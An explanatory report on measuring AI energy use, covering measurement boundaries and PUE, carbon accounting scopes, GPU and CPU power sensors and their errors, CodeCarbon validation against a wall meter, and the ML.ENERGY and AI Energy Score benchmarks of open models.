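# How AI energy use is measured: hardware telemetry, training case studies and data-centre accounting

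## What is counted when AI energy is measured

The energy use of artificial intelligence (AI) is the electricity that computers use to build and run AI models, plus the electricity their buildings need for cooling and power supply. Most of those computers are in data centres. The International Energy Agency estimates that all data centres, for AI and everything else, consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and expects them to consume about 950 in 2030 (cited in Llopis-Garcia, 2026, *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*). Published figures for a single chatbot answer differ by two orders of magnitude. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, gathered 134 published estimates of the energy one AI task uses and found that most of the spread comes from which equipment authors count and what piece of work they measure, two choices they often leave implicit.

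### Power, energy and their units

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, in watts (W). Energy is power multiplied by time. One watt is one joule (J) per second, so a machine that draws 1 W for an hour uses 3,600 J, or one watt-hour (Wh). The larger units are the kilowatt-hour (kWh) used on household bills, the megawatt-hour, the gigawatt-hour and the terawatt-hour (TWh), each a thousand times the one before. A terawatt-hour is therefore a trillion watt-hours. Studies of single AI answers usually report energy in joules or watt-hours, while national statistics use terawatt-hours.

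Dividing energy by time gives average power, so the 485 TWh for 2025 is equivalent to a steady draw of about 55 gigawatts. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, together they draw one gigawatt on average, about the output of a large power reactor.

### Training, inference and the shared server

*Understanding AI Energy Use*, by Koomey and Masanet, describes training as the process in which a model learns from large datasets by adjusting its internal parameters. Developers do this periodically, on very powerful machines. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. Each request takes far less computation than training, but requests keep arriving as long as the model is in use. How the two compare over a model's life depends on how many people use it. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026), a review of 61 studies, brings together estimates that range from rough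 parity to inference taking the large majority.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often parts of words. It first processes the whole prompt, a step called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each new token. Output therefore takes more energy per token than input. Llopis-Garcia's accounting method assigns an input token 0.30 times the energy of an output token.

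While producing an answer, an accelerator (a chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, such as a GPU or Google's TPU) spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and one fetch can serve many requests. Operators therefore usually process requests together, which they call batching. The energy per answer usually falls as the batch fills, but larger batches tend to make each user wait longer.

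No meter registers the energy of one answer, so analysts measure the energy a machine uses over an hour, or a whole fleet uses over a day, and divide it among the requests. Every per-answer figure therefore depends on a rule for dividing the energy, which is called allocation.

### The measurement boundary

The measurement boundary is the list of equipment and activities whose energy a figure includes. Bahi divides it into five parts, which largely follow the scheme that *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied to Google's own machines. The example here is a hypothetical server with eight accelerators that answers 20,000 requests an hour.

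The accelerators draw 4 kW, which over an hour is 4,000 Wh, or 0.20 Wh per answer. They cannot work without the host, meaning the processors, memory and other server parts around them. The host draws another 1.5 kW, which brings the total to 0.275 Wh per answer.

The next component is idle capacity, the unused machines that the operator keeps powered for traffic peaks and failures. Suppose this server's share of them draws 0.5 kW. Facility overhead is the electricity for cooling, power conversion and the rest of the building. Analysts usually add it by multiplying by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.1, each kilowatt-hour for computing needs a further 0.1 kWh for the building. The multiplier also applies to the idle machines, because they need cooling too.

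| What the figure includes | Power | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 4.0 kW | 0.20 Wh |
| Accelerators and host | 5.5 kW | 0.275 Wh |
| Accelerators, host and facility overhead | 6.05 kW | about 0.30 Wh |
| Accelerators, host, idle capacity and facility overhead | 6.6 kW | 0.33 Wh |

Every row is correct, and the last is 1.65 times the first. Elsworth and colleagues found a ratio of 1.72 in Google's production fleet, and Bahi uses that number to scale up other people's accelerator-only measurements. It is probably the best number available for this purpose, but it describes one company's machines in one month. An operator with more idle server capacity or a less efficient building would have a higher ratio.

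PUE alone can change the result considerably. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52 across the facilities in its 2026 survey, but 1.36 when weighted by capacity. At 1.52, the invented server would need 0.46 Wh per answer instead of 0.33 Wh. Researchers who don't know the actual PUE commonly assume a value between 1.5 and 1.8, according to *From Cradle to Cloud*, and others leave out overhead, which is equivalent to assuming 1.0. A low PUE also doesn't prove that a site uses resources efficiently. PUE doesn't measure how much useful work the servers do with their electricity, and operators can often lower it by using water for cooling, as *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* points out.

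Idle capacity is the hardest part for outsiders to measure, because only the operator knows how many spare machines it keeps. Of the 132 estimates in Bahi's database that give an energy value, 127 count the accelerators, 112 the host and 94 the facility overhead. Only Google's counts idle capacity in full. One modelling study supplies 91 of the database's rows, so these tallies partly reflect one research group's habits, but data on idle machines is still scarce.

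The fifth part is embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware and buildings and are spread over the working life of both. Analysts usually report them in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a unit that expresses all greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. They have no row in the table for this reason, and analysts add them after converting energy use into emissions.

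The external network, the user's device and model training lie outside all five parts, and Elsworth and colleagues leave them out. Llopis-Garcia does include a share of training, by spreading the energy of the final training runs over all the tokens a model serves before its retirement. This requires guessing the number of tokens, which providers do not publish.

### The functional unit

A figure also needs a functional unit, the piece of work the energy is attributed to, such as one answer, one image or one task for a software agent. The term comes from life-cycle assessment, the study of a product's impacts from manufacture to disposal. "One answer" is a loose unit because answers vary in length. If the invented server's answers average 400 tokens, 0.33 Wh per answer is about 3 J per output token. If users started asking for answers twice as long, the server would finish fewer per hour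 and use more energy on each, even though its efficiency had not changed.

The choice of unit can affect an energy figure far more than the choice of boundary. After scaling estimates to a common boundary of server plus facility overhead, Bahi arrives at 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for an answer from a model that first works through long hidden reasoning, and 150 Wh for one task delegated to a coding agent, though the last figure rests on a single source. Even for short answers, 33 estimates range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, mostly because they describe models of very different sizes. The five that describe either the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini or a typical large commercial deployment fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Their agreement is encouraging, although only one of them is a measurement.

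### From energy to emissions

To convert electricity use into emissions, an analyst multiplies the kilowatt-hours by a carbon intensity, the grams of CO2e released per kilowatt-hour generated. The result depends heavily on where the machines are. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) gives a United States average of 369 g of carbon dioxide per kWh and estimates that the electricity used by 403 very large data centres was 52% more carbon-intensive, at about 560 g. The invented server's 0.33 Wh per answer would cause 0.12 g of carbon dioxide at the national average and 0.18 g at the higher value.

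The two accepted ways of choosing the carbon intensity come from the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose standards are among the most widely used for corporate emissions. Its *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines both. The location-based method uses the average intensity of the grid on which a company operates, and the market-based method uses the intensity of the electricity the company has chosen to buy. Companies must report the location-based result, and the market-based one too where contracts exist.

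Elsworth and colleagues give Google's location-based emissions factor for 2024 as 345 g per kWh and its market-based factor as 94 g per kWh. The market-based factor is lower because Google had contracted to buy carbon-free electricity. The hypothetical answer uses the same amount of electricity either way, but its emissions are 0.11 g with the location-based factor and 0.03 g with the market-based factor.

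People disagree about how well a contract reflects the power a machine actually ran on. GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* explains that, under the present rules, a building in California can match its night-time consumption with certificates from daytime generation in Texas. The organisation proposed that large companies match their consumption hour by hour with purchases from generators that could plausibly supply them. The proposal received little support in the consultation that closed in January 2026, least of all from companies and industry groups. Some respondents objected that the method is meant to record purchases, so a physical link is irrelevant. Others wanted even stricter rules that would give credit only for newer clean-energy projects. In July the protocol's standards board asked for further work on several alternatives. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces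 pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) gave 2027 as the date for the new standard, after a second consultation.

The choice of method also changes how much embodied emissions seem to matter. NVIDIA reports about 1,312 kg CO2e for manufacturing its eight-GPU HGX H100 baseboard, as quoted in *From Cradle to Cloud*. If the invented server used one continuously for five years, at 20,000 answers an hour, the board would add 0.0015 g to each answer. That is a little over 1% of the electricity emissions at the US average, but about 5% at Google's market-based factor. These figures exclude the rest of the server and the building. Llopis-Garcia attributes 2.8% of the footprint of inference on a world-average grid to the whole server and 1.3% to the construction of the data centre. *From Cradle to Cloud* also reports assessments in which embodied emissions reach the same order of magnitude as those from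 operation, so the share is still very uncertain.

Companies report their emissions in three scopes, which GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* defines. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as the diesel generators behind a data centre. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, heat or cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, including those from manufacturing the servers it buys.

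Different companies can report the same kilowatt-hour under different scopes. An AI developer that runs its own data centre reports the electricity under Scope 2. A firm that pays for access to the developer's model reports its share of those emissions under Scope 3, as a purchased service. Llopis-Garcia notes that this overlap is intended. Because of it, adding up company totals does not give the total emissions of AI. The scope for leased equipment can depend on who controls it, so a developer may have a small Scope 2 figure because it runs its models on another company's machines.

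### Measured, modelled and stated figures

Bahi labels each of the 134 estimates by how it was obtained, which is separate from the boundary that defines what it covers. For 22 of them, the energy was metered while the work ran. Another 98 are modelled, meaning they were calculated from assumptions about speed, power and how busy the machines were. One is stated without a method or boundary. It comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh. Most of the rest are hybrids, such as measured GPU energy doubled to allow for everything else.

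A common form of modelling multiplies hours of use by thermal design power (TDP), the manufacturer's rated maximum for a chip or server. The result can be wrong because a chip does not always run at its maximum. *Scout* (2026) notes that a physically correct equation with assumed parameters "remains an estimate". It also warns against treating one component's reading as the consumption of the whole device, an error that can affect measured figures as easily as modelled ones. For example, an exact reading of 0.20 Wh for the invented server's accelerators leaves out 0.13 Wh of the server's full 0.33 Wh, and a rough model of the whole server might come closer.

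Measured figures also tend to include some modelling. Instruments could measure the server's 4 kW and 1.5 kW directly, but the 0.5 kW for idle machines would still depend on an allocation rule, and the PUE would typically be an average for the whole site over a year. *Green AI* (2025), a review of measurement methods, found no unified approach that spans several levels of the system, from component to facility.

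The methods in use fall into three families. *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts* (2026) makes a similar distinction between tools that track or approximate energy and the accounting of clouds and infrastructure. Telemetry reads power or energy from instruments in or attached to the hardware while it runs. Anyone can do this on their own machine, but only the operator can do it for a commercial service. A training case study documents how a particular model was trained, using its GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour), hardware and location. Only the developer has these records unless it publishes them. Data-centre accounting starts from the electricity used by a building, company or country and allocates it to customers or uses. Operators have the meter readings and bills, while outsiders work from company reports or counts of servers shipped by manufacturers.

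Operators hold nearly all the data needed to measure the energy use of deployed AI services. Llopis-Garcia found in 2026 that no major provider publishes its inference energy per token. Outsiders therefore have to use proxy estimates, which combine measurements of other systems with assumptions about the closed one.

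## Reading power from the chip: GPU sensors and CodeCarbon

NVIDIA builds a power sensor into its GPUs, so anyone who runs a model on their own NVIDIA GPU can read the card's power draw with one command. The ML.ENERGY benchmark of open models and many smaller studies rely on these readings. The sensor covers only the GPU, so software has to measure the rest of the machine's power use with other sensors or estimate it from assumptions.

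### From current to joules

A plug-in GPU card takes most of its power from the machine's power supply at 12 volts. On its way to the GPU, the current passes through shunt resistors, which have a very low, known resistance. A small monitoring chip works out the current by dividing the voltage across a resistor by its resistance. Multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-Time Power Measurements*, took several cards apart and found 5-milliohm shunt resistors and a current monitor on an RTX 2060 Super. A current of 10 amperes through such a resistor produces 0.05 volts across it, and the power at 12 volts is 120 W. Yang and colleagues found neither part on cards of the old Fermi generation or on some cheap later ones.

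NVIDIA's software averages the power measurements over a short window and publishes a new value at fixed intervals, typically every 100 milliseconds (ms) on recent cards. The window's length depends on the GPU model and sometimes on the driver version. Programs read this value through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), a programming interface for monitoring and managing GPUs. The command-line tool most people use, nvidia-smi, is also built on NVML, according to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) notes that the reading covers the whole card, including its memory and associated circuitry.

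To get energy, a tracking program polls NVML at regular intervals, multiplies each power reading by the time since the previous one and adds up the products:

Energy = Σ (power reading × interval)

Three readings of 290, 300 and 310 W taken one second apart add up to 900 J, or 0.25 Wh. This sum is correct only if each reading matches the average power over its one-second interval. Polling faster than the card updates its reading doesn't help, because NVML then returns the same value several times.

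Data-centre GPUs also have an energy counter, which keeps a running total in millijoules. A program reads it before and after a task and subtracts to get the energy used. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), a study of training methods, found the counter on data-centre cards and on server editions of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, but not on the workstation and consumer cards that most academic groups own. It also reports that nvidia-smi's list of fields wrongly showed the counter as missing on the Blackwell cards, and that only a direct NVML query revealed it.

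### The Oxford tests

Yang and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, tested more than 70 GPUs from 12 hardware generations. They had physical access to about 20 of them, and measured these with an external meter between the power supply and the GPU, taking 5,000 readings a second. The meter did not cover one minor supply line, so it could understate a card's draw by up to 10 W.

The researchers' test program switched the GPU between heavy arithmetic and sleep, so its true power followed a square wave of known height and length. Any averaging or gap in the sensor's coverage distorts this wave in a recognisable way, so they could work out the averaging window even for GPUs in remote clusters, where they had no meter.

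Under constant load, each card's readings had an almost exactly linear relationship to the meter's, but the slope was usually off by up to 5%. NVIDIA's documentation gave the error as 5 W, whereas 5% is 35 W on an H100 drawing 700 W. The error differed even among five cards of the same model, which Yang and colleagues attribute to manufacturing tolerances in the shunt resistors. Comparing two programs on one card is therefore safe, but a difference of a few per cent between two cards may be only sensor error. Across thousands of cards the errors may partly cancel, though Yang and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. NVIDIA's documentation has since changed the figure to 5%, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

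Timing errors were much larger. On the A100 and H100, the software averaged power over 25 ms but published a value only every 100 ms, so its readings missed 75% of the runtime. The H100's default reading is averaged over a full second, which responds too slowly for short programs. If a program repeatedly draws 200 W for 25 ms and then 80 W for 75 ms, its true average is 110 W, but the readings could always be 200 W or always be 80 W, depending on when the 25 ms window opens. In practice, when Yang and colleagues ran the same 325 ms program four times in a row on an A100, nvidia-smi gave readings anywhere from 80 to 200 W.

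They recommend the following corrections:

- Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds. On cards with a partial window, insert eight short pauses so that the window falls on different parts of the work.
- Do four such trials, with a random delay before each.
- Discard the readings from the start, while the reported power is still climbing, and shift the rest earlier to make up for the averaging delay.

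Across nine workloads, including image classification and the language model BERT, nvidia-smi's readings from a single run had an average error of 39.27%. The corrections reduced it to 4.89%. Nearly all of the remaining error came from the resistors. Adjusting for each card's slope and offset would remove that too, but measuring them requires an external meter.

The sampling gap matters most for short tests, such as timing a single prompt. On a server that works for hours, the readings cover many different parts of the computation, so their average should approach the true average unless the work repeats in step with the 100 ms cycle. Measuring for longer does not reduce the error of a few per cent from the resistors.

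### NVIDIA and AMD sensors since then

NVIDIA's next product, the GH200, was worse in this respect. It combines a CPU and a GPU in one package, and Yang and colleagues found that its readings covered only 20 ms of GPU activity and 10 ms of CPU activity in every 100 ms. The option labelled as the GPU's instantaneous power also included the CPU's power. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an open-source external meter, reports that NVIDIA's instantaneous readings still update about ten times a second. Researchers have had to lengthen their test programs artificially to collect enough samples.

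Several groups now use the energy counter instead of the power reading. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues chose it for their H100 and H200 tests because a power reading averaged over a second cannot resolve a short burst of text generation (*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, 2026). At RWTH Aachen University, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues derived the power of 208 H100s from their counters during four weeks of normal operation (*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, 2026). They say the counters integrate power continuously, which would mean that they miss no spikes. *Minibatch persistency* also treats the counter as exact for its purpose.

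*Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026), by contrast, calls naive use of the counter unreliable on the A100 and H100, because the underlying sensor samples only about a quarter of the runtime. It takes this from the Oxford group's *Part-Time Power Measurements*, but those experiments concern the power readings and don't establish whether the counter adds up the same partial samples or uses a more complete signal inside the card. A square-wave test of the counter against an external meter would settle the disagreement. Without one, it seems prudent to repeat short measurements even when using the counter.

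The sampling problem persists in the power readings of GPUs that are still in wide use, and two studies of NVIDIA's newest GPUs, the Blackwell generation, can't show whether the company has fixed it. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, polled NVML 20 times a second on B200 and B300 servers but did not test the sensor. They also read only one GPU in each group of eight and assumed that the other seven drew about the same power. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, read the energy counters of two RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards and acknowledge that they had no external meter to check their server's total.

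AMD's sensors have received less attention. In *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes*, McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues (2026) used much the same square-wave method to test 512 MI250X GPUs in the Frontier supercomputer and 480 MI300A chips in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise cluster. AMD smooths the MI250X's power reading over an undocumented window, and the reading took a few seconds to climb from idle to full load. The energy counter refreshes every millisecond. McDaniel and colleagues calculated power by dividing each increase in the counter by the time elapsed, and the result followed the square wave closely. On the MI250X, this method missed changes only when they came faster than about every 4 ms.

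The power that McDaniel and colleagues derived on Frontier was still about 9% lower than the readings of separate sensors on the motherboard. Those sensors measure the electricity before its final conversion to the low voltage that the chip needs, and the team expected conversion losses of 5–10%, so the two sets of readings could both be accurate. The chip's own counter leaves out these losses, even though they are part of the electricity used to run the GPU.

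### The processor, and what trackers add

Intel's Running Average Power Limit (RAPL) is the usual source of energy readings for the host's processors. Its counters cover the processor package and, on many machines, the memory. As with a GPU's energy counter, a program takes two readings and subtracts the first from the second. Unlike NVML, RAPL usually requires administrator rights to read.

Sources disagree on how directly RAPL measures power. Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025), in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, describe its output as estimates. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* states that modern Intel chips base the values on hardware measurements, and cites a 99% correlation with power at the wall. That correlation shows that the two readings rise and fall together, but they could still differ in size. Luo and colleagues provide better evidence on size, since RAPL's processor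 power on their server differed by only 0.1–0.6% from the readings of the board's management controller. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* found no comparable validation for AMD's processors.

Trackers combine these sources. CodeCarbon, a widely used Python package, polls NVML and RAPL while a program runs, adds up the energy and multiplies it by the carbon intensity of the local grid. CarbonTracker does a similar job for training runs and can predict a run's total from its first passes through the data. Zeus, a library from the ML.ENERGY group, reports the energy used between two points that a programmer marks in the code. All three depend on the sensors, so any sensor error carries into their results.

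When a component has no readable sensor, a tracker must either leave it out or assume a value. CodeCarbon includes a table of rated processor power, which lists the Intel i9-13900K at 125 W, and it estimates memory power from the amount installed. Its totals can therefore mix measured and assumed power. To prevent confusion between the two, the software behind *Minibatch persistency* stores the method that produced each energy value. If no method works, it records the value as missing rather than as zero, which would look like a very efficient run.

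Simpler calculators use no sensors. Users of the ML Emissions Calculator enter their hardware and the hours it ran, and the tool multiplies the hours by a fixed power draw, usually the hardware's thermal design power (TDP).

### CodeCarbon against a wall meter

Both approaches leave out part of the machine, and Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, measured how much this affects energy estimates. Fischer plugged a workstation with an i9-13900K processor and one RTX 4090 GPU into a household energy meter costing less than €10. The meter had no data output, so a camera photographed its display at the start and end of each experiment and software read the digits. Fischer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, with three repetitions, and compared the meter readings with CodeCarbon and with a fixed-power estimate.

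CodeCarbon's estimates were always too low, generally by 20–30%. They followed the differences between models fairly well but left out the power supply, the fans and the other parts outside the processors. The fixed-power estimate was wrong in both directions, by up to 40%. It used 300 W for the GPU with every model, which was too much for small classifiers and too little for large language models. The most demanding model drew 534 W at the wall. Part of that shortfall arises because the calculator lists the RTX 4090 at 300 W, while NVIDIA rates it at 450 W.

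Errors grew when Fischer ran the image classifiers on the processor instead of the GPU. For one of them, EfficientNetV2S, CodeCarbon's error per 1,000 images rose from 12 J to 5,225 J. These are absolute errors, so part of the increase reflects the extra energy a processor needs for the same work. They are still a reason for caution when using trackers on machines without a GPU.

Fischer proposes that tools could correct such errors with constant factors. A user who knows that CodeCarbon reads 25% too low on a particular machine can divide its result by 0.75. But finding the right factor for a different machine is difficult.

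### From one desktop to a server

Fischer's percentages come from one desktop computer with one GPU, and a server has different processors, fans and power supplies. But servers also have components that neither NVML nor RAPL covers, so the reason for the underestimate still applies. Luo and colleagues measured how power divides in a server with two GPUs and two large Intel processors, using NVML, RAPL and the server's management controller, which reports the power of the whole system. While the server ran a coding agent, the averages were as follows.

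| Components included | Power | Share of the server's total |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 785 W | 56% |
| GPUs, processors and memory | 1,132 W | 81% |
| Whole server | 1,406 W | 100% |

A tool that read only the GPUs would have missed 44% of the power. One that also read the processors and memory, as CodeCarbon tries to do, would have missed 19%, close to the lower end of Fischer's range. Fans accounted for roughly half of that 19%, and most of the rest was lost in power conversion. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues had the server answer a steady stream of chat requests, and by their figures only 12–16% of the power was then used outside the GPUs, processors and memory. CodeCarbon would probably underestimate by somewhat less on this server than on Fischer's desktop, provided it could read the processor counters.

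The GPUs' share of server power stayed between 55% and 59% in all of Luo and colleagues' workloads, and they cite an earlier data-centre study that found about 60%. Multiplying the GPU reading by 1.7 or 1.8 is therefore a reasonable first guess at the power of a busy server, though it may not work for a server that is less busy.

Multiplying GPU power by a fixed factor to estimate server power fails when the GPUs are waiting. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, compared NVML with external meters on two machines during training. The two readings had a linear relationship, with a constant gap that they attribute to the host's base power. This suggests adding a fixed number of watts instead of multiplying. When Luo and colleagues' coding agent stopped to run a test or a shell command, the combined power of the two GPUs fell to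 about 150 W. Multiplying by 1.8 gives 270 W for the whole server, but the other components alone averaged 621 W over the whole workload, and the CPUs stayed active during these pauses.

None of these corrections covers idle capacity or facility overhead.

### Who can read the sensors

Kim and colleagues describe several levels at which electricity can be measured: NVML and RAPL for components, a management controller for the server, metered power strips for the rack and a main meter for the building. Each higher level gives a more complete total but makes it harder to tell which component or program used the energy. Fewer people also have access to the higher-level meters. Fischer's method works for a machine under a desk, but a data centre needs power strips with a meter on each outlet, which only the operator can install or read.

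A cloud customer who rents a whole GPU can usually query NVML. The customer may not be able to read RAPL, because it requires administrator rights on the physical machine and cloud providers often hide it from virtual machines. Only the provider has access to the management controller and the power strips. CodeCarbon may therefore give the customer a measured value for the GPU and a value from a table for the processor.

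Sharing adds a further problem, because the sensors don't measure each user's consumption separately, so someone has to allocate the energy among the users. NVML gives one total for a GPU, even if several programs are using it. AMD's MI250X contains two separate GPU dies but reports a single value for both, and the MI300A reports one value for its processor cores, GPU and memory combined.

Vellaisamy and colleagues measured the simplest case, in which every request in a batch is identical. If B requests run together and each produces N tokens, the energy per request is the measured total divided by B, and the energy per token is the total divided by B × N. With 16 requests to a small Llama model on an H200, raising the output from 10 to 512 tokens per request increased the total from 1.19 to 5.93 kJ. The energy per request rose from about 74 to 371 J, while the energy per token fell from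 7.46 to 0.72 J because the energy used to process the long prompt was spread over more tokens.

In a commercial service, requests differ in length and join or leave the batch at different times, so splitting the energy equally among them would attribute some of a long answer's energy to a short one.

Users of a hosted model cannot see these readings, but operators can. Wassermann and colleagues logged their cluster's GPUs once a minute as part of routine monitoring, and Google has measured power across the machines that serve Gemini. An outsider can run an open model on similar hardware but must guess how busy the commercial servers are, which affects the energy used per token. On Luo and colleagues' server, the same model used 2.96 J per output token at one request a second and 0.92 J at 16 requests a second.

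## Benchmarks of open models: ML.ENERGY and the AI Energy Score

The developer of an open model has published its parameters, so anyone with access to suitable GPUs can download the model and measure its energy use. Two public leaderboards collect such measurements. Engineers at the University of Michigan run ML.ENERGY, which gives a server as many requests as it is set to process at once. Researchers at Salesforce and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, lead the AI Energy Score, which gives a model one request at a time. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the two methods' results differed by a factor of six.

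### How ML.ENERGY measures an answer

*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 models on six tasks, including chat, coding and image generation. The researchers rented Amazon servers with A100 or H100 GPUs and ran the language models on vLLM, open-source software that companies also use to serve models commercially. The chat prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The researchers let each model answer at its natural length so that the results would include the extra energy that wordier models use. Mistral Large's answers, for example, were 36% longer on average than Mixtral 8×7B's.

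The ML.ENERGY benchmark measures only GPU energy, using the Zeus library. Chung and colleagues chose this boundary because the same GPU models appear in many different servers, so other people can reuse the results.

vLLM adds a new request to the batch whenever an earlier one finishes, so requests overlap and none has its own energy reading. The researchers submit all the prompts together and wait until the batch reaches the maximum size they have set. They count energy and tokens only while it stays there, a period they call the steady state. This leaves out the beginning and end of the test, when the server is partly empty. The energy of an average answer is then:

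Energy per answer = (steady-state energy ÷ steady-state output tokens) × mean output tokens per answer

If the GPUs used 1,000,000 J while producing 2,000,000 tokens, each token would take 0.5 J, and an average answer of 400 tokens would use 200 J, or 0.056 Wh. The formula spreads the energy of reading the prompts over the output tokens. This works for an average over the whole set of prompts, but it would understate the energy of a single request with a long prompt and a short answer. Image generators are simpler to measure because all the requests in a batch start and finish together, so the researchers can divide the batch's total energy by the number of requests.

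Chung and colleagues also estimated energy use from the GPUs' thermal design power. These estimates were nearly always too high, and the one for a small coding model on H100s was 4.1 times the measured energy.

### How the AI Energy Score measures an answer

The AI Energy Score documentation lists ten tasks, each with 1,000 inputs drawn equally from three datasets. The team runs each model through a task ten times on H100 GPUs, always with a batch size of one, and averages the results. CodeCarbon records the energy used by the whole machine, but the score includes only the GPU energy.

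Models receive one to five stars relative to others on the same task. The star bands divide the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal parts, so one very inefficient model can push most of the others into the top band. In image generation, seven of the 12 models have five stars. The team recalculates the stars at each update, but a model's watt-hours stay the same.

A configuration file on Hugging Face for a text-generation run of an 8-billion-parameter model on an A100 sets the output at exactly ten tokens per prompt. The prompts for this task average 369 tokens, so most of the text the model processes is input.

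| | ML.ENERGY | AI Energy Score, text generation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests processed together | As many as the chosen setting allows | One |
| Serving software | vLLM | PyTorch and the Transformers library |
| Answer length | Chosen by the model | Ten tokens in the published configuration |
| Energy counted | GPUs | GPUs |
| Division among requests | Energy per token × mean answer length | Total ÷ number of prompts |

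### Why a larger batch uses less energy per answer

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. To produce the next token, the GPUs have to read essentially all of it from their memory. One such read yields one token for a single request and 100 tokens for a batch of 100 requests. GPUs also draw static power whether or not they are doing useful work, and producing more tokens per second spreads that energy over more tokens.

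A simple model divides the energy into a part S that the whole batch shares and a part r that each token needs for itself:

Energy per token = S ÷ batch size + r

With invented values of 40 J for S and 0.4 J for r, a token takes 40.4 J alone, 4.4 J in a batch of ten, 0.8 J in a batch of 100 and 0.44 J in a batch of 1,000. Energy per token falls steeply at first and then levels off.

Measured curves have the same shape. Pronk and Zhao (2025), in *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM*, sent between 5 and 5,000 simultaneous requests to small models on a desktop computer with two RTX 3090 GPUs. Energy per request fell until about 100 simultaneous requests and then stayed level. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five on data-centre GPUs. One coding model approached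 its minimum energy per token at a batch size of about 512. For DeepSeek R1, a far larger model, energy per token was still falling at the largest batch that fitted in the memory of eight GPUs.

Memory limits how many requests can be processed at once because each request needs its own cache, a store of intermediate results for all the text so far. The cache grows with every token, and other requests cannot share it. Users' tolerance for delay also sets a limit. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the 2025 study by Chung and colleagues found that generating a token every 77 milliseconds used 44% less energy than the fastest setting. At that speed, text still appears faster than most people read.

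### The disagreement over Llama 3.1 70B

Elsworth and colleagues found the sixfold difference when they compared published measurements with Google's own. For Llama 3.1 70B, one benchmark implied about 1.7 Wh per prompt (580 prompts per kilowatt-hour) and another about 0.28 Wh (3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour). The lower energy figure comes from ML.ENERGY. The higher one matches the AI Energy Score, whose December 2025 leaderboard gives 1,720 Wh per 1,000 prompts for Llama 3 70B, the previous version of the same size. The leaderboard doesn't list the 3.1 version, although the project's results folder shows that the team tested both.

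The AI Energy Score covers only GPUs, so the measurement boundary can't explain why its figure is higher. The 0.28 Wh, however, may include more than GPU energy. Elsworth and colleagues class the non-GPU part of ML.ENERGY figures as estimated, and they mention that *MIT Technology Review* doubled ML.ENERGY's measurements to allow for cooling and other equipment. If the 0.28 Wh includes such an allowance, the GPU readings differ by more than sixfold.

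Batch size is the obvious explanation. Elsworth and colleagues expect a batch of one to raise the energy per prompt because it leaves the accelerators underused. Across the batch sizes the Michigan group tried, larger batches cut energy use by a factor of three to five. That would account for most of the gap, and reducing the batch to one request should raise energy use further.

But accounting for answer length widens the gap. If the 70B test also stopped after ten tokens, the AI Energy Score test used 1.7 Wh to produce a few words, or about 620 J per output token. ML.ENERGY measured 0.28 Wh for a complete chat answer. If that answer had 400 tokens, it used 2.5 J per token, roughly 250 times less. Processing the prompt accounts for some of the 620 J, but smaller models on the same leaderboard used very little energy on similar prompts.

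The leaderboard results suggest that the number of GPUs also affects energy use. Yi-1.5-34B, which fits on one H100, used 56 Wh per 1,000 prompts. Llama 3 70B has about twice as many parameters but used 31 times as much energy. At 140 gigabytes, it is too big for one 80-gigabyte H100, so it belongs to the class of models that the team tests on several GPUs. With only one request to process, GPUs that share a model can spend much of their time waiting for one another while still drawing power. This probably explains much of the increase, though the software may also have moved data inefficiently. Apertus-70B, which is the same size as Llama 3 70B, used only 698 Wh per 1,000 prompts, so size alone does not determine energy use.

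If energy had only doubled along with the number of parameters, Llama 3 70B would have needed about 0.12 Wh per prompt, less than half the ML.ENERGY figure. The sixfold gap is therefore the net effect of several differences, some of which partly offset each other, so it is not a valid correction factor for batching.

### Answer length and reasoning

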